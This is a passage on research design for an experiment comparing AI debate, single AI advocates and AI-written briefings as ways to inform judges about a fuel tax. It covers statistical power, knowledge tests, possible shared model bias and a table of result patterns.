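On the favorable reading, the facts support the tax somewhat more than people realized, and judges learned this from both the debate and the briefing. A single advocate could shift support by 40 points depending on which side a coin toss assigned it, but in the debate an opponent kept either side from swaying the verdict that much. Debate would then be a good substitute for a briefing when nobody trusts an AI to write a neutral one.

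The results for debate (57%) and the briefing (58%) are close, but they don't rule out a difference of several points. With 390 judges in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 points in the briefing's favor to 6 points in debate's. Narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side of the estimate would take about 2,100 judges per condition.

Another explanation is that the two sides' persuasive effects partly cancelled out. The case for the tax raised support by 25 points and the case against lowered it by 15. Adding both effects to the unaided 50% gives 60%, close to the debate's result. Vivid language may have pulled judges both ways, and they may have ended up near the briefing's figure by coincidence, without learning anything about the bill.

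A knowledge test can help separate these two readings. Researchers could ask ten factual questions relevant to the tax, such as whether a second bill returns the revenue to households. These questions have known answers, even though the main question doesn't. They should cover facts from both the briefing and the debate, as well as any false claims the debaters made. Judges should answer them after giving their verdict, so that the test doesn't influence it. Suppose unaided judges get 40% right and those who read the briefing get 70%. A score near 70% after the debate would favor the first reading, and one near 40% would favor the second.

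Asking judges how much they feel they learned is no substitute, because in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues that feeling was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

A high test score wouldn't prove that the facts changed anyone's verdict, because attentive judges might learn the facts and still be swayed by the more eloquent side. To check, researchers could leave one fact, such as the second bill, out of the briefing, or run a debate in which neither side may mention it. If the briefing without the second bill leaves support at 51%, that fact accounts for 7 of the full briefing's 8 points. A low score isn't conclusive either, because a panel member might change her verdict because of a good argument about what people owe future generations, without learning more about the bill. Her written reasons would be more informative than her test score.

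A third reading is that the briefing and debate conditions agree because they share one AI model's bias. The same model wrote the briefing and both sides of the debate, so if it had a mistaken belief about who pays fuel taxes, the mistake could appear in both. The knowledge test would not detect this if the same model had also written the answer key.

Repeating the experiment with another company's model is an obvious check, but it may not reveal a slant that the models share. When Hewitt and colleagues had people discuss policies with six AI models from different developers, the models shifted opinions in very similar ways. Only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, showed any sign of a difference between models, and that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The models may have had similar effects because they all gave people the same sound information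 or because they share the same slant.

A briefing written by supporters and opponents of the tax would be a better check. If it leaves support at 50% while the AI's briefing raises it to 58%, something in the AI's choice or presentation of the material caused the shift, and the writers can compare the two texts to find it. If both briefings raise support to 58%, a bias peculiar to AI is less likely, though the human writers may have relied on the same mistaken research. Other useful checks are swapping the debaters' sides, measuring how often judges agree, and asking the judges again a week later.

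The table lists patterns that a full experiment could produce, assuming that researchers matched the conditions and had enough judges and questions.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo differs from unaided judgment | Taking part changes verdicts even without relevant arguments | Whether people thought harder or guessed again |
| Debate matches the briefing, and judges know more after both | Both work at least partly by informing people | Whether both repeat the same AI model's mistakes |
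| Debate matches the briefing, but judges know no more after the debate | Opposing persuasion may have cancelled out | Whether arguments about values changed minds for good reasons |
| Verdicts depend strongly on the single consultant's side | One advocate has a lot of influence | Whether judges trust it too much or it has good arguments |
| Debate differs from double consultancy | Rebuttals change verdicts | Whether they expose errors or introduce a misleading framing |
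| Debate differs from a briefing with the same facts | The contest changes how judges weigh the facts | Whose weighting is better |
| An AI's briefing shifts verdicts and a human-written one doesn't | The AI's selection or presentation matters | Whether the AI is biased or the human writers missed something |
| Every condition gives the same share of "yes" | The arguments don't change the overall split | Whether judges kept their views or switched in equal numbers both ways |
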